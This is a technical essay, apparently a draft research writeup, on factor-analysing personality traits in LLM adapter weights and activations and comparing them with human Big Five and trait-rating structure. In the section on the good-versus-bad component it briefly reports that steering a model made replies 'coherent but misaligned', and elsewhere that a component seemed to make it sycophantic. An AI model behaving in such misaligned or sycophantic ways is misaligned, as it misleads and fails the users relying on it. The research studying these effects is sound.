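The persona-curvature wiki's *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026) is a useful example because the project recorded its failed checks along with its results. *Persona Cartography* (2026) trained adapters to raise or lower each of the Big Five traits, and this project extends that work to a much longer list of traits. The text is a public working draft dated 8 September 2026 and intended for the forum LessWrong, with gaps for experiments that were still running. There is no sign of a finished post. Claude compiled the surrounding wiki from the project's files.

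The project trained 134 adapters on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, one for each trait adjective. A hundred of the adjectives are Goldberg's markers, and the other 34 come from Condon's list of 2,818. For each adjective, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a character description of 120 to 200 words, called a constitution. GLM-4.5-Air then wrote two replies to each prompt, one in that character and one in the opposite character. Direct preference optimisation used these pairs to train the adapter, making the in-character reply more likely relative to the opposite one.

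The *Construction* page on the companion site for Personality in weight space describes two precautions. First, the project kept only the 445 of 500 prompts for which the teacher produced usable pairs for every trait. The teacher failed more often for some traits than for others, so a difference in prompts could otherwise have looked like a difference in character. Second, the project replaced a paragraph in an early version of the constitutions before the main run. The paragraph listed one Goldberg marker for each Big Five factor, which could have introduced the structure the study was looking for.

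An adapter of this kind changes a weight matrix W by adding the product of two thin matrices:

W ← W + 2BA

All 134 adapters started from the same random matrix A, which moved by only about 1.5 per cent during training, so their changes can be compared number by number. The project subtracted the average change from each adapter's change, then measured the similarity of two adapters as the cosine between the results. The resulting 134-by-134 table of cosines takes the place of the correlation matrix in a human study. Each adapter is a variable, like an adjective, and the model's weights take the place of the people.

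### How many axes to keep

Researchers commonly use a scree plot, which shows the eigenvalues in descending order. They look for an elbow, the point where the curve flattens, and keep the axes before it. *Exploratory Factor Analysis*, a textbook chapter, advises against relying on the elbow alone, because finding it often requires interpretation. For the 134 adapters, the first six eigenvalues are 16.6, 14.3, 6.5, 5.0, 3.4 and 2.8. The largest drop comes after the second, but the values keep falling, so one reader might keep two axes and another four. The persona-curvature wiki's *Weight-space geometry* calls the elbow unusable.

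The Kaiser rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which means the component accounts for more variance than a single variable does. Here it keeps 18 components. The rule ignores sampling error, which produces eigenvalues above 1 even when the variables are unrelated. Two unrelated variables will show some small correlation r in any sample, so the eigenvalues of their correlation matrix are 1 + r and 1 − r. If r is 0.1, the larger eigenvalue is 1.1, and the rule keeps a component that reflects only chance.

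Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, estimates how large the eigenvalues would be by chance:

1. Generate random, unrelated data with the same number of variables and rows as the real data.
2. Calculate the eigenvalues, and repeat many times (500 in this study).
3. Compare the largest real eigenvalue with the 95th percentile of the largest random ones, the second with the second, and so on.
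4. Stop at the first real eigenvalue that fails to exceed its random counterpart.

Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, describes a version that shuffles each column of the real data separately. This keeps each variable's distribution but destroys the relations between variables.

The random eigenvalues depend heavily on the number of rows. With p unrelated variables and N rows, the largest is close to (1 + √(p/N))² when p and N are both large. For 134 variables, that is about 3.8 with 150 rows and 1.7 with 1,528. Chance correlations are weaker with more rows, so smaller real eigenvalues pass the test.

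In a questionnaire study, N is the number of respondents. The adapters have no equivalent. Each one changes millions of numbers, but those numbers do not vary independently, so counting them all would make almost any pattern look significant. The persona-curvature wiki's *Factor analysis of the adapter Gram* therefore gives the result for a range of assumed sample sizes. (A Gram matrix is a table of inner products, from which the cosines come.)

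| Assumed number of rows | Factors kept |
|---|---|
| 150 | 5 |
| 300 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 8 |
| 1,528 | 9 |
| 5,809 | 12 |
| 20,000 | 14 |

The project's reference sample size of 1,528 is the low end of an estimate from an earlier study of a different model, which went up to 5,809. Sample sizes in that range give nine to 12 factors, and getting five would require a sample size of about 150. The project extracted five anyway so that it could compare them with the Big Five, and the companion site calls this a choice.

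Keeping nine factors mainly splits extraversion, agreeableness and intellect into narrower traits, because 100 of the 134 words are Big Five markers and left little else for the extra factors to capture. Neither five nor nine factors account for all the differences between the adapters. The first five components explain 34 per cent of the variance (their eigenvalues sum to 45.8 out of 134), and it takes 20 to explain half.

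The variance that the factors leave unexplained is not necessarily noise. In the project's earlier study of 100 adapters on Qwen2.5-3B, five factors left 47 per cent of the average adapter's variance unexplained. The persona-curvature wiki's *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B* attributes 17 per cent of the total variance to random variation in training. About 63 per cent of the unexplained variance was therefore reproducible and specific to single traits. Five broad factors may summarise such a set of adapters well, but they leave out much of what distinguishes one adapter from another.

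### Rotating the factors

The project extracted its factors by principal axis factoring. This method replaces each 1 on the diagonal of the correlation matrix with the variable's communality, the share of its variance that the common factors explain. It first estimates each communality from how well the other variables predict that variable. It then extracts the factors, recalculates the communalities from the loadings, and repeats these two steps until the communalities stop changing. In the example of talkative, energetic, cooperative and trustful, each communality is 0.6. Replacing the 1s with 0.6 lowers the eigenvalues from 2.0, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4 to 1.6, 0.8, 0 and 0, so two factors account for everything the four words have in common.

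The next step is to rotate the factors, usually toward simple structure, in which each variable loads strongly on one or a few factors and close to zero on the rest. This makes the factors easier to name. Orthogonal rotations, such as varimax, keep the factors uncorrelated, while oblique rotations, such as oblimin, let them correlate if that brings the small loadings closer to zero.

Orthogonal and oblique solutions can describe the same correlations. In the orthogonal solution for the four adjectives, each word loads 0.76 on its own pair's factor and 0.13 on the other. In an oblique solution, the loadings are 0.77 and exactly 0, and the factors correlate at 0.33. Both solutions give a correlation of 0.6 between words in the same pair and 0.2 between words in different pairs. In the oblique solution, the 0.2 comes from 0.77 × 0.33 × 0.77. One researcher could therefore report two independent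 traits, each weakly related to the other's words, while another could report two correlated traits, each related only to its own words. Tupes and Christal suspected that this kind of difference caused the early disagreement over the number of human factors, since Cattell had used oblique rotation and Fiske orthogonal.

Researchers who use an oblique rotation should report the correlations between factors, because a large correlation may mean that they have split a single trait in two. Among the five factors from the 134 adapters, the largest correlation is 0.28 and the average is 0.12. The choice between oblique and orthogonal rotation therefore matters less here than the number of factors.

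### Measuring whether two factors match

Tucker congruence compares two columns of loadings, a and b, for the same variables:

φ = Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² · Σbᵢ²)

Tucker's congruence coefficient is 1 if two columns of factor loadings are proportional with the same signs, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are proportional with opposite signs. By convention, 0.85 is a fair match, and at 0.95 the factors can be treated as equal.

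Suppose the target for extraversion gives talkative and energetic a 1 and the other two words a 0. The unrotated first component of the four-adjective example has a loading of 0.71 on every word, so

φ = (0.71 + 0.71) / √(4 × 0.71² × 2) = 0.71

After orthogonal rotation, the component's loadings are 0.89, 0.89, 0.11 and 0.11, and φ rises to 0.99. The same data now give an almost perfect match instead of a poor one.

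Congruence can also be high by accident, because the formula doesn't subtract the average loading. Take the columns of loadings (0.9, 0.3, 0.9, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3). Their correlation is zero, so words that load highly in one are no more likely than the rest to load highly in the other, but their congruence is 0.80. This can happen on any scale where every item loads in the same direction, and it may be why chance alone gave such a high congruence when 37 models answered the work-engagement questionnaire.

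The 134-adapter study used targets with positive and negative entries, which keeps chance values low. Each target gives +1 to the markers of one end of a Big Five factor, −1 to the markers of the other end, and 0 to all other words. By the project's estimate, a random rotation would score about 0.1 to 0.2. These are the factors it found:

| Factor | Words at its ends | Congruence with the Big Five |
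|---|---|---|
| Warmth | agreeable, trustful / rude | Agreeableness 0.66 |
| Competence | conscientious, neat / negligent, sloppy | Conscientiousness 0.57, intellect 0.21 |
| Fearful withdrawal (reversed) | imperturbable end / fearful, timid, insecure | Emotional stability 0.41, extraversion 0.34 |
| Arousal | extraverted, talkative / unexcitable, relaxed | Extraversion 0.54, emotional stability −0.35 |
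| Imagination | imaginative, creative / unimaginative, simple | Intellect 0.68 |

None reaches 0.85. The targets partly explain this, since real markers never load equally and the 34 additional words count as 0 in every target, however strongly they load. If those words accounted for a quarter of a factor's squared loadings, which is roughly their share of all the words, even a perfect match on the markers would reach only 0.87. Correcting for this would raise Imagination from 0.68 to about 0.79, still short of a fair match.

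The persona-curvature wiki's *Do the recovered factors map onto the Big Five?* argues that the markers for extraversion and emotional stability lie in one plane, but that two of the recovered factors run diagonally across it, at roughly 45 degrees to the human axes. Fearful withdrawal groups shy and anxious words together, and Arousal contrasts excitable people with calm ones. A target that combined extraversion and emotional stability in the best proportions would match Arousal at 0.64 and Fearful withdrawal at 0.53, which is close to the other three results. The best match in each row doesn't show this relationship.

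### The good-versus-bad component

The first unrotated component of personality data often contrasts desirable traits with undesirable ones. This happens whenever desirable traits correlate positively with each other. If five desirable traits have a correlation of only 0.3 between every pair, the first component is their sum and accounts for 44 per cent of the variance.

Good qualities can correlate for several reasons. People who like someone tend to rate that person well on everything, and a teacher model asked to write as a careless person may also make the character less intelligent and less kind. Principal component analysis puts this shared variation in the first component, whatever its cause.

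In the project's earlier study, for example, the first component of the 100 adapters accounted for 22.8 per cent of the variance, with unintellectual, sloppy and careless at one end and steady, careful and helpful at the other. To measure how evaluative a factor is, the project compared it with a target that has +1 for every positively keyed marker and −1 for every negatively keyed one. A perfect Big Five factor scores 20/√(20 × 100) = 0.447 on this target because its 20 markers are among the 100, so only a higher score suggests that a factor is more evaluative than a Big Five trait. The first unrotated factor scored 0.82. After oblimin rotation, the highest score was 0.57, and each of the five factors matched a different Big Five trait.

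Before rotation, the adapters seem to differ mainly in whether their trait is desirable. After rotation, they differ along five fairly distinct but correlated traits. Both descriptions fit the data equally well, and the first can still be useful. When the model was steered towards the undesirable end of the first component, a judge rated up to 12 per cent of its replies as coherent but misaligned. Steering along a control direction at the same strength produced none, and no single rotated factor reproduced the effect. The measure is imperfect, because some replies flagged when steering along other directions were only rambling or manic in style.

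The good-versus-bad component doesn't always come first. Among the 134 adapters on Qwen3.5-4B, the first component runs from emotional flooding to procedural composure and combines agreeableness with low conscientiousness. The good-versus-bad contrast is strongest in the fourth unrotated factor, at 0.585, and no rotated factor scores above 0.315. The two studies used different models, training recipes and data, so it is unclear which of these differences changed the component's position.

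### Two controls for factor structure

Parallel analysis compares the adapters with random numbers, but adapters trained from one model on the same prompts could resemble each other for reasons unrelated to personality. The project therefore trained two sets of 100 control adapters, described in *The null control arms* on the persona-curvature wiki.

For the shuffled control, the project swapped the preferred and rejected replies in half of each trait's pairs. This kept the training text the same but left the adapters no consistent character to learn. Their largest eigenvalue was 1.22, and parallel analysis kept no factors at any assumed sample size up to 5,809. The shared base model, prompts and starting point therefore do not produce the factors by themselves. At an assumed sample size of 20,000, however, parallel analysis kept ten factors in these adapters, which is a good reason to distrust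 the bottom row of the earlier table.

The permuted control left each trait's pairs intact but labeled them with another trait's name, so the adapter called "active" learned from the data for "thrifty". According to the persona-curvature wiki's *Factor analysis of the null arms*, this set kept eight factors at the reference sample size, as expected, because renaming variables does not change the eigenvalues. The control tests the match with the Big Five. Its best congruence was 0.24, compared with 0.41 to 0.68 for the real adapters, so rotation and the freedom to pick the best match cannot explain the real values.

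When the project renamed the permuted adapters after the data they had learned from, it recovered the original five factors with congruences of 0.98 to 1.00. This is weaker evidence of replication than it appears, because the renamed adapters were trained on the same data with the same random seed as the originals, which made them nearly repeats of the same training runs.

A better test of replication used a second random starting point for 40 of the traits. The new adapters had an average cosine of 0.018 with the old ones. The method predicts a value this low because each adapter works within a random 64-dimensional subspace of a 2,560-dimensional space, and two such subspaces overlap by about 64/2,560 = 0.025. The similarities among the 40 traits hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.997 between the two runs. Studies of adapters with different starting points should therefore compare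 the similarities among traits rather than the individual directions.

The shuffled adapters used as controls clustered slightly by Big Five factor, with an agreement of 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The real adapters scored only 0.10, and the wiki contains no explanation for these results.

More seriously, neither control can show whether the factors reflect the model itself or the text it learned from. The project's earlier study tested this without using the weights. It converted the training replies into vectors with a separate text-embedding model, took the difference between preferred and rejected replies, and ran the same factor analysis. The average congruence with the Big Five was 0.731 for the text and 0.750 for the adapters. This suggests the adapters had mostly reproduced how the teacher model writes about character. The draft reports no such comparison for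 the 134 adapters, so the same explanation could also apply to them.

### The same factors in prompted activations

The project next looked for the factors in a model without trait training. It gave the original Qwen3.5-4B each constitution as a system prompt, averaged the model's activations over its answers to 64 questions, and subtracted the average without a system prompt. The similarities between traits in these activations had a correlation of 0.70 with the similarities between adapters.

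The project also compared the positions of the traits with a Procrustes fit, which rotates one set of points to lie as close as possible to another set representing the same items. R² is the share of the variance in one set that the other accounts for after the fit. With five factor coordinates for each of the 134 traits, R² was 0.74, compared with 0.04 when the project shuffled the traits. With principal component coordinates, it was 0.54. Even without this fit, each factor correlated with its namesake, at 0.92 for Warmth and 0.81 to 0.83 for the other four.

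This is good evidence that the factors, including the diagonal split of extraversion and emotional stability, are not peculiar to adapter training. But both sets of measurements relied on the same constitutions, and the questions came from the training prompts, so both results could reflect Claude's idea of what a timid or an imaginative person is like. New constitutions by a different author would provide a stronger test, as acknowledged in the draft.

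### Names, and a region without one

The words with the highest loadings may not describe what a factor does. The project steered the model along each factor and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the replies without knowing which direction had produced them. At the strength of one adapter, subtracting Competence lowered the rating for the matching trait by 3.5 points on a seven-point scale. Adding it raised the rating by only 0.7 because the unsteered model already scored high. The persona-curvature wiki's *Factors and axes* describes the effect as a diligent manner rather than actual competence. Steering along Fearful withdrawal changed all the rated traits, so its name is the least certain.

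Steering the model along one principal component seemed to make it sycophantic, so the project named the component "sycophancy". The project later withdrew the name because the training data that pushed the model in that direction came from timid and self-pitying characters.

The project searched the space of the five factors for the direction farthest from every trait adapter and found one 54.8 degrees from the nearest adapter. The first interpretation was that this direction might be a disposition English has no word for, but that needed other evidence, because any finite list of words leaves a widest gap somewhere.

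The project looked for that evidence by transferring the direction to the prompted activations, where the gap was 47.8 degrees, no different from the 47.7 degrees for a control with shuffled weights. It also trained adapters for three adjectives that seemed to fit the region, "cavalier", "blasé" and "insouciant". These were 66 to 87 degrees away from it, farther than existing adapters.

The persona-curvature wiki's *Steering the unnamed direction on the factor chart* reports the last test, which was steering. The direction's position on the map correctly predicted whether the rating would rise or fall for three of the Big Five traits, and the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.74. Predictions for a random direction in the same space were almost as accurate, with three of five correct and a correlation of 0.73. At the strongest negative setting, the model got stuck repeating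 itself in ten of the 24 replies.

An earlier version of the analysis, which built the space from principal components instead of factors, gave a much better result. The widest gap passed the steering test on all five traits, with a correlation of 0.81. The apparent trait therefore depended on how the project built the space, and the draft now describes the gap as a real geometric feature that the evidence does not support calling a disposition.

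### A checklist for claims about the number of dimensions

A reader who meets the claim that a model has, say, five dimensions of personality can put these questions to it:

1. What are the variables, and what are the rows? If the rows are weights or activations, the study should report the number of factors over a range of assumed sample sizes.
2. Who or what chose the number? A count fixed in advance to match the Big Five is legitimate for a comparison, but it is no evidence that the model has five dimensions.
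3. How much variance do the axes leave out, and how much of that recurs when the researchers repeat the training or measurement?
4. Could the word list have produced the number? Goldberg's markers favour five factors, and a study that relies on them should repeat the analysis with words chosen in some other way.
5. Does the claim survive a change of rotation? A dominant good-versus-bad axis that disappears under oblimin is a fact about correlated traits, and the study should describe it as one.
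6. What are all the congruences, including the second-best ones, and what would chance give? A value of 0.6 can be far above chance and still far from a match.
7. Do the factors vanish when training has no consistent trait to teach, and does the match with human traits vanish when the labels are wrong?
8. Does the training text have the same factors on its own? If it does, the result may describe the author of the text.
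9. Do the factors return with a new random seed, new descriptions of the traits and another model?
10. Does steering along each axis change the behaviour that its name predicts, and does it do so better than a random direction from the same space?

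## Comparing a model's map of traits with the human one

Tucker congruence compares factors, so the result depends on the researcher's choice of how many factors to keep and how to rotate them. Directly comparing the relations between traits avoids both decisions. The researcher takes a list of traits, measures how closely each pair is related in human judgements and in the model, and checks whether the same pairs are closely related in both. The earliest studies of this kind looked only at the trait words.

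### What language alone gives

Cutler and Condon used DeBERTa, an older kind of language model that fills in missing words. They gave it a sentence beginning "Those close to me say I have a", followed by two blanks and then an adjective such as "talkative". The model computes 1,024 numbers at each blank, and averaging the two sets of numbers gives a vector for the adjective. Repeating this for 435 adjectives produces a table like the ones psychologists use, except that each row is one of the 1,024 positions in the vector instead of a person.

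The human data were 899 self-ratings and peer ratings on the same adjectives. Of the 94,395 pairs of adjectives, 75 per cent had correlations with the same sign in the human data and the model. Most of the disagreements involved human correlations close to zero, and only 4.5 per cent of all pairs had a statistically significant human correlation with the opposite sign to the model's. The model's correlations were also larger, with an average size of 0.25 compared with 0.09 in people. Cutler and Condon attribute this difference to noise in the human ratings. Some raters seem to have misunderstood words. In the human data, the nearest neighbours of "transparent" were "animated", "gossipy" and "meek", while the model placed it near "candid" and "truthful".

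The match was good for three broad components and poor after that. The model's fourth component mixed emotional words with philosophical ones, and only seven adjectives loaded mainly on the fifth. Cutler and Condon tried many sentences and models before choosing these, which could have made the match look better than it was. But when they combined eight sentences, the congruences for the first three components were 0.93, 0.83 and 0.81, slightly higher than with a single sentence.

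In newer models, Suh and colleagues found five components that explain 74.3 per cent of the variance in adjective probabilities. The number of components probably reflects the stories used, which GPT-4 wrote from the 32 possible combinations of high and low on the Big Five traits. The components also don't fully match their names. "Careless" has the highest loading on the extraversion component, and the ten words at one end of the openness component include "anxious", "withdrawn" and "cold" but no openness words. Even so, the first component alone separated stories by extraverted authors from those by introverted authors with 90 per cent accuracy, so the models could clearly detect that trait in a story.

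The six groups that Bouguettaya and Stuart made from 2,818 adjectives were much less useful, because they barely distinguished one Reddit forum from another. In most forums, a single negative group covered more than 83 per cent of the adjectives in the comments. Groups built around known Big Five words did better. When Bouguettaya and Stuart sorted the 300 items of a personality inventory into five groups, four resembled Big Five traits, but none resembled extraversion.

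The choice of method explains at least part of this failure. K-means clustering puts each word in the group with the nearest centre, whereas a factor has two ends. "Shy" and "talkative" belong to the same factor because they correlate negatively, but k-means would normally put them in different groups. Five two-ended traits could therefore need ten groups, in which case six groups would not show them. Bouguettaya and Stuart acknowledge that k-means may be unsuitable, although they tried other clustering methods and saw little difference. Their result is a good reason not to cluster isolated words, but it doesn't overturn the evidence that language models capture which traits go together.

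### Seventy-seven million ratings

Geng and colleagues compared a chat model's activations with a much larger set of human judgements, taken from an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters on scales from 1 to 100, such as cowardly to brave. About 3.4 million participants gave 77.4 million ratings of 2,125 characters on 499 scales. Each participant rated only about 20 random combinations of character and scale, so reliable scores depend on averaging the ratings for each combination, typically 26 of them.

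The researchers dropped scales about things such as age, appearance and occupation, and scales with fewer than ten characters towards either end. Each remaining scale had a profile of 2,000 average ratings, one per character. The human matrix contains the correlation between each pair of profiles, which shows, for example, whether people tend to rate brave characters as generous too. Matrices built from two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.998, so noise in the ratings can hardly explain any mismatch with the model.

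For the model's matrix, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct role-played characters from both ends of each scale. For example, it might be prompted to play Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning. It then described what it would do in each of ten scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Flash had written these to bring out the difference between the two ends without naming either. Each end had five characters, and the model answered each scenario three times per character, giving 150 answers per end. GPT-4.1-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept those below 30 for one end and above 70 for the other. The trait vectors come from the layer 20 activations for these answers.

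This worked for 385 scales. Each entry in the model's matrix is the correlation between two trait vectors, calculated over their 3,584 numbers. Both matrices therefore cover the same 73,920 pairs of traits.

### The Mantel statistic

The Mantel statistic is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of pairs. Here is an invented example with three traits:

| Pair | Human | Model | Model with "warm" and "clever" swapped |
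|---|---|---|---|
| kind, warm | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| kind, clever | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| warm, clever | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The statistic is 1 with the correct labels and −0.5 after the swap. A permutation test shuffles the labels many times, always moving a trait's row and column together, and counts how often a shuffled matrix matches the human one as well as the real matrix does. The usual significance test for a correlation would be wrong here because it treats the pairs as independent, when each of the 385 traits appears in 384 of them. In the example, the three traits have only six possible orders, and two of those give a statistic of 1, so even a perfect match could easily happen by chance.

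For the 385 real traits, the statistic was 0.765. The shuffled values averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0037, and none came close to 0.765, which rules out chance. Squaring the statistic gives 0.59, so the human matrix accounts for about 59% of the variation in the model's.

The Mantel statistic ignores the overall size of the correlations. In the example, the match is perfect even though all the model's correlations are smaller than the human ones. Ignoring size is reasonable for trait vectors, because correlations computed across the numbers in an activation need not be as large as those computed across characters. It is less reasonable when a model's simulated respondents stand in for people.

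For six traits, *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) therefore adds two measures to the matrix correlation. One is the share of trait pairs whose correlations have the same sign in both matrices. The other is the Frobenius distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between all corresponding entries of the two matrices, which is 0.35 in the example. The study also compares groups of 100 people with each other to show how good a match to expect from samples of that size. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) classifies the human correlation for each of 28 pairs of measures as preserved, exaggerated, weakened or reversed in populations simulated by models such as Claude Sonnet 5. A researcher who cares about one relation needs this detail, because an overall statistic can be high even when a pair is reversed.

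### Synonyms and casting

A model could score well on the Mantel test just by treating synonyms as similar. To check this, Geng and colleagues linked any two scales whose human ratings had a correlation of at least 0.8, positive or negative, and then removed every pair of scales connected directly or through other scales. The Mantel statistic fell only to 0.708.

This control is stricter than it sounds. It removed 15,297 pairs, which is possible only if at least one chain contained more than 80 scales, and scales at opposite ends of a chain that long are unlikely to be synonyms. The model therefore captures a good deal about how distinct traits relate.

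The choice of characters is a more serious problem, because the researchers picked the five highest-rated and five lowest-rated characters on each scale from the same human ratings that they later used for comparison. They made 3,850 selections across the 385 scales but used only 877 characters, so each character was selected more than four times on average. If Baelish is selected for both "cunning" and "treacherous", the two trait vectors will be similar partly because he is in both, and he is in both because people rated him that way. The choice of characters could therefore carry some of the human structure into the model's matrix.

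To test how much the names mattered, the researchers compared three kinds of prompt on the 220 traits for which all three worked. The statistic was 0.775 with a character and a trait, 0.707 with only a character, and 0.635 with only a trait. The trait-only figure is the safest estimate of what the model has learned about the traits themselves. The higher figures may partly reflect the choice of characters, or a famous character may help the model portray a trait more fully.

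Without names, however, the model failed to act out the unpleasant end of 18 of 54 morally loaded scales, so the 220 traits leave out some of the worst vices.

The match also varies between traits. A trait's score is the correlation between its row in the human matrix and its row in the model's. The median score was 0.80. Empath–psychopath scored 0.92, Coke–Pepsi 0.10 and activist–nonpartisan −0.14. The traits with the lowest scores tend to be those on which people rated most characters near the middle, so the human ratings had little structure to match.

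### From acting to reading

If the trait vectors capture traits and not just the style of the model's own answers, they should also work on text the model didn't write. Geng and colleagues collected lines from Wikiquote for 256 characters who had not appeared in the prompts. They ran each character's lines through the model, averaged the activations, and correlated this average with every trait vector. This gave each character a profile of 385 scores to compare with the human ratings.

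The correlation between a character's two profiles had a median of 0.33 and was positive for 95 per cent of the characters. The median was 0.40 on the 195 traits for which the matrices matched best. The quotations contained almost no trait words, so the model could not simply have relied on those.

Another possible explanation is that the model may have recognised famous lines and drawn on what people have written about the character. Its errors suggest that this is not the full explanation. Little John's blunt lines scored as cold and self-interested, although people rate him as a warm companion. A reader who had only his words to go on would make the same mistake.

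The profiles may also have agreed because most characters share some traits. If people rate most characters as fairly brave and the model gives nearly every text a high score for bravery, the correlations will be positive whoever is speaking. The permutation test shuffled the traits, not the characters, so it doesn't rule this out. Comparing each character's dialogue with a different character's ratings would show how much of the 0.33 is specific to the character.

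### Why two axes here and five elsewhere

The two leading components of these trait vectors, competence and warmth, together explain 59 per cent of the variance. Scales such as knowledgeable–ignorant, vague–precise and diligent–lazy load on competence, and friendly–unfriendly, forgiving–vengeful and grumpy–cheery load on warmth. In 1968, Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues found a comparable pair, one social and one intellectual, in people's judgements of how similar trait words are. Social psychologists now call these dimensions warmth and competence and use them to describe first impressions. The pair may not come first in every model, since the first component of Lu and colleagues' trait vectors contrasts conscientiousness with impulsiveness.

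The Big Five came largely from people rating themselves and their acquaintances, and the size of the factors depends heavily on the range of people rated. Peabody and Goldberg had students rate themselves and their peers on the same 57 scales. In self-ratings, each of the five factors accounted for between 5 and 11 per cent of the variance. Agreeableness accounted for 13 per cent in ratings of peers the students liked and 11 per cent in ratings of peers they disliked, but 23 per cent when the two groups were combined. Popular fiction has both heroes and villains, so it is much closer to the combined group. A broad evaluative axis should therefore be large in ratings of fictional characters, and also in a model that plays those characters.

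Thinking about traits in general also tends to simplify them. Four judges rated how similar trait words were in meaning for Peabody and Goldberg. Ratings from the two who saw connections between many traits yielded essentially three broad factors, while ratings from the two who saw most pairs as unrelated yielded six distinct ones. A model that acts out one extreme after another may resemble the first two judges.

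Locke, in *Are Descriptions of the Self More Complex Than Descriptions of Others?*, found that people sometimes saw themselves in more detail than they saw others and sometimes in less, depending on whether the words were favourable and how close the other person was.

Rotation also makes the Big Five look more equal in size. In Cutler and Condon's reanalysis of the human ratings of 435 adjectives, varimax rotation lowered the first component's share of the variance explained by all five from 32 to 27 per cent and raised the third's from 18 to 21 per cent. Geng and colleagues did not rotate their components.

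Two dimensions are a fair summary of the broadest contrasts between traits, much as they are for a person's first impressions, but they leave out 41 per cent of the differences. The 385 trait vectors have an effective rank of 5.2, and it takes 21 components to cover 90 per cent of their variance.

### What a match can show

A close match between the matrices shows that the model has learned which traits people associate with each other, but not that its own behavior varies in the same way. A model could match the human matrix exactly and still treat every user with the same warmth and care. Its warmth and care would then have no variance, so there would be no correlation between them to compare with the human one.

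The model's behavior could also vary in a way the matrix would not predict. If long conversations made an assistant friendlier but less precise, for example, friendliness and precision would correlate negatively in its replies, even if their trait vectors were at right angles. To check, a researcher would have to score replies given without a role prompt and build a third matrix from the scores. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is structural and doesn't test whether the model uses this geometry when it writes. They also studied only one small model, so their suggestion that any capable learner would find the same structure remains a conjecture.

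### Do the human ratings describe people or words?

The human matrix may be a poor guide to how people behave. In the 1970s, the anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade argued that people who rate someone from memory fill gaps in what they remember by relying on which words have similar meanings. For example, a rater who remembers that a colleague is friendly will also mark her as warm, even if she never did anything warm. On this view, called the systematic distortion hypothesis, the structure of personality ratings comes largely from language. Shweder and D'Andrade accepted that people differ in stable ways, but denied that the differences are organised as the traits suggest.

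Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, summarise the evidence from seven studies that recorded behaviour as it happened and later asked the observers for ratings. The correlations between traits in the ratings closely followed how similar the trait words were in meaning, with an average correlation of 0.75. The correlations between the recorded behaviours had a correlation of only 0.26 with word similarity and about 0.25 with the pattern in the ratings. In one older study of 30 boys at a summer camp, loud expressions of delight or disapproval correlated 0.08 with talking a lot at the table when observers recorded each behaviour, but 0.92 in later ratings.

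Romer and Revelle reply that the recording method caused the mismatch. Observers usually ticked the one category that best fitted what they saw. If someone acts in a dominant way, the observer ticks "dominant" and leaves "extraverted" blank, although the behaviour was probably both. If observers tick only one category per act and use each of eight categories once, every pair correlates at −0.14, even if their meanings overlap heavily.

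They tested this with eight graduate students, who read 32 short descriptions of imaginary people, such as one who was self-confident at a meeting. Half the students chose which of eight traits best fit each description, and the other half rated each description on all eight. Everyone then rated the people from memory. The pattern of trait correlations in the immediate records correlated 0.45 with the pattern from memory for the students who chose one trait, and 0.91 for those who rated all eight.

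The experiment shows that ticking one category can create apparent distortion where memory has changed little. It can't show that real behaviour has the same structure as the ratings, because the students read descriptions that already contained trait adjectives. Romer and Revelle accept that word meaning shaped the immediate ratings too, but they regard this as part of using words correctly, not as a bias. In *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, Semin and Greenslade narrow the dispute by separating adjectives from verbs. They argue that verbs for specific behaviours distinguish what people do in particular situations, and that similarity of meaning doesn't affect these verbs in the same way.

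Peabody and Goldberg argue instead that ratings of real people seem to contain more than judgements about words, because judgements about words have a simpler structure. If the ratings were only such judgements, the two structures should be the same. Conscientiousness also correlates with college grades, which shows that at least one factor predicts something other than another rating.

Psychologists still have to separate the reasons why two judgements of a person may correlate. Leising, Borgstede and colleagues (2025) list several in *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?* The characteristics may share a cause, or one may affect the other. The words may overlap in meaning, the rater may like or dislike the person, or the rater may tend to agree with everything.

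Some of these matter less for the ratings of fictional characters. Averaging over many raters, who each answer a few random questions, should remove most individual habits and grudges. It won't remove the overlap in meaning or a dislike that everyone shares, such as dislike of a villain. Real causes for traits occurring together are also mostly absent, since a fictional character is cruel and cunning because a writer thought the two went together. The 77 million ratings are therefore excellent data on how people think traits combine, but they are weak evidence of what living people are like.

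A language model learns from text, so it would match these ratings whether word meanings shape them, as Shweder and D'Andrade argued, or the words reflect how people behave, as their critics argued. The Mantel result therefore can't settle the dispute, and it gives no reason to expect that traits will correlate in a model's behavior as they do in people.

Anyone who builds the third matrix will face the same problem, because another language model will probably score the replies. A judge that picks one label per reply will hide real correlations, and one that scores every trait at once may add correlations that come from the meanings of the words. Romer and Revelle thought each behaviour should ideally have a separate observer, which they called "perhaps Utopian" with human observers. A model can easily do this by scoring each trait in a new conversation. But copies of one judge still interpret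 the words the same way, so the study should also include behaviours that need no judge, such as the length of a reply or whether the tested model changed a correct answer when a user objected.

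## Linking questionnaire scores to directions in activations

A questionnaire gives each persona a score on a named trait, and activations give it a position in the persona space. If researchers take both measurements on the same personas, they can use regression to find the direction in the activations that goes with a higher score on, say, extraversion. They could then link a component of the space to a named trait without having to interpret it from the roles at its ends. They could also score a model from its activations, without asking it to describe itself.

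### Joining the two measurements

The procedure has five steps:

1. Give every persona the inventory, asking each item in a new conversation and averaging forward and reverse-keyed items separately to detect acquiescence.
2. Have every persona answer a set of unrelated questions, and average its activations over the replies.
3. Extract the main components from these averages, and calculate each persona's coordinates on them.
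4. Fit a regression that predicts the trait score from the coordinates.
5. Use the regression to predict the scores of personas that played no part in steps 3 and 4.

The questions in step 2 should be unrelated to the inventory. The activation just before a model answers "4" to an inventory item already contains information about that answer, so a regression on such activations would mostly learn to detect the answer the model is about to give.

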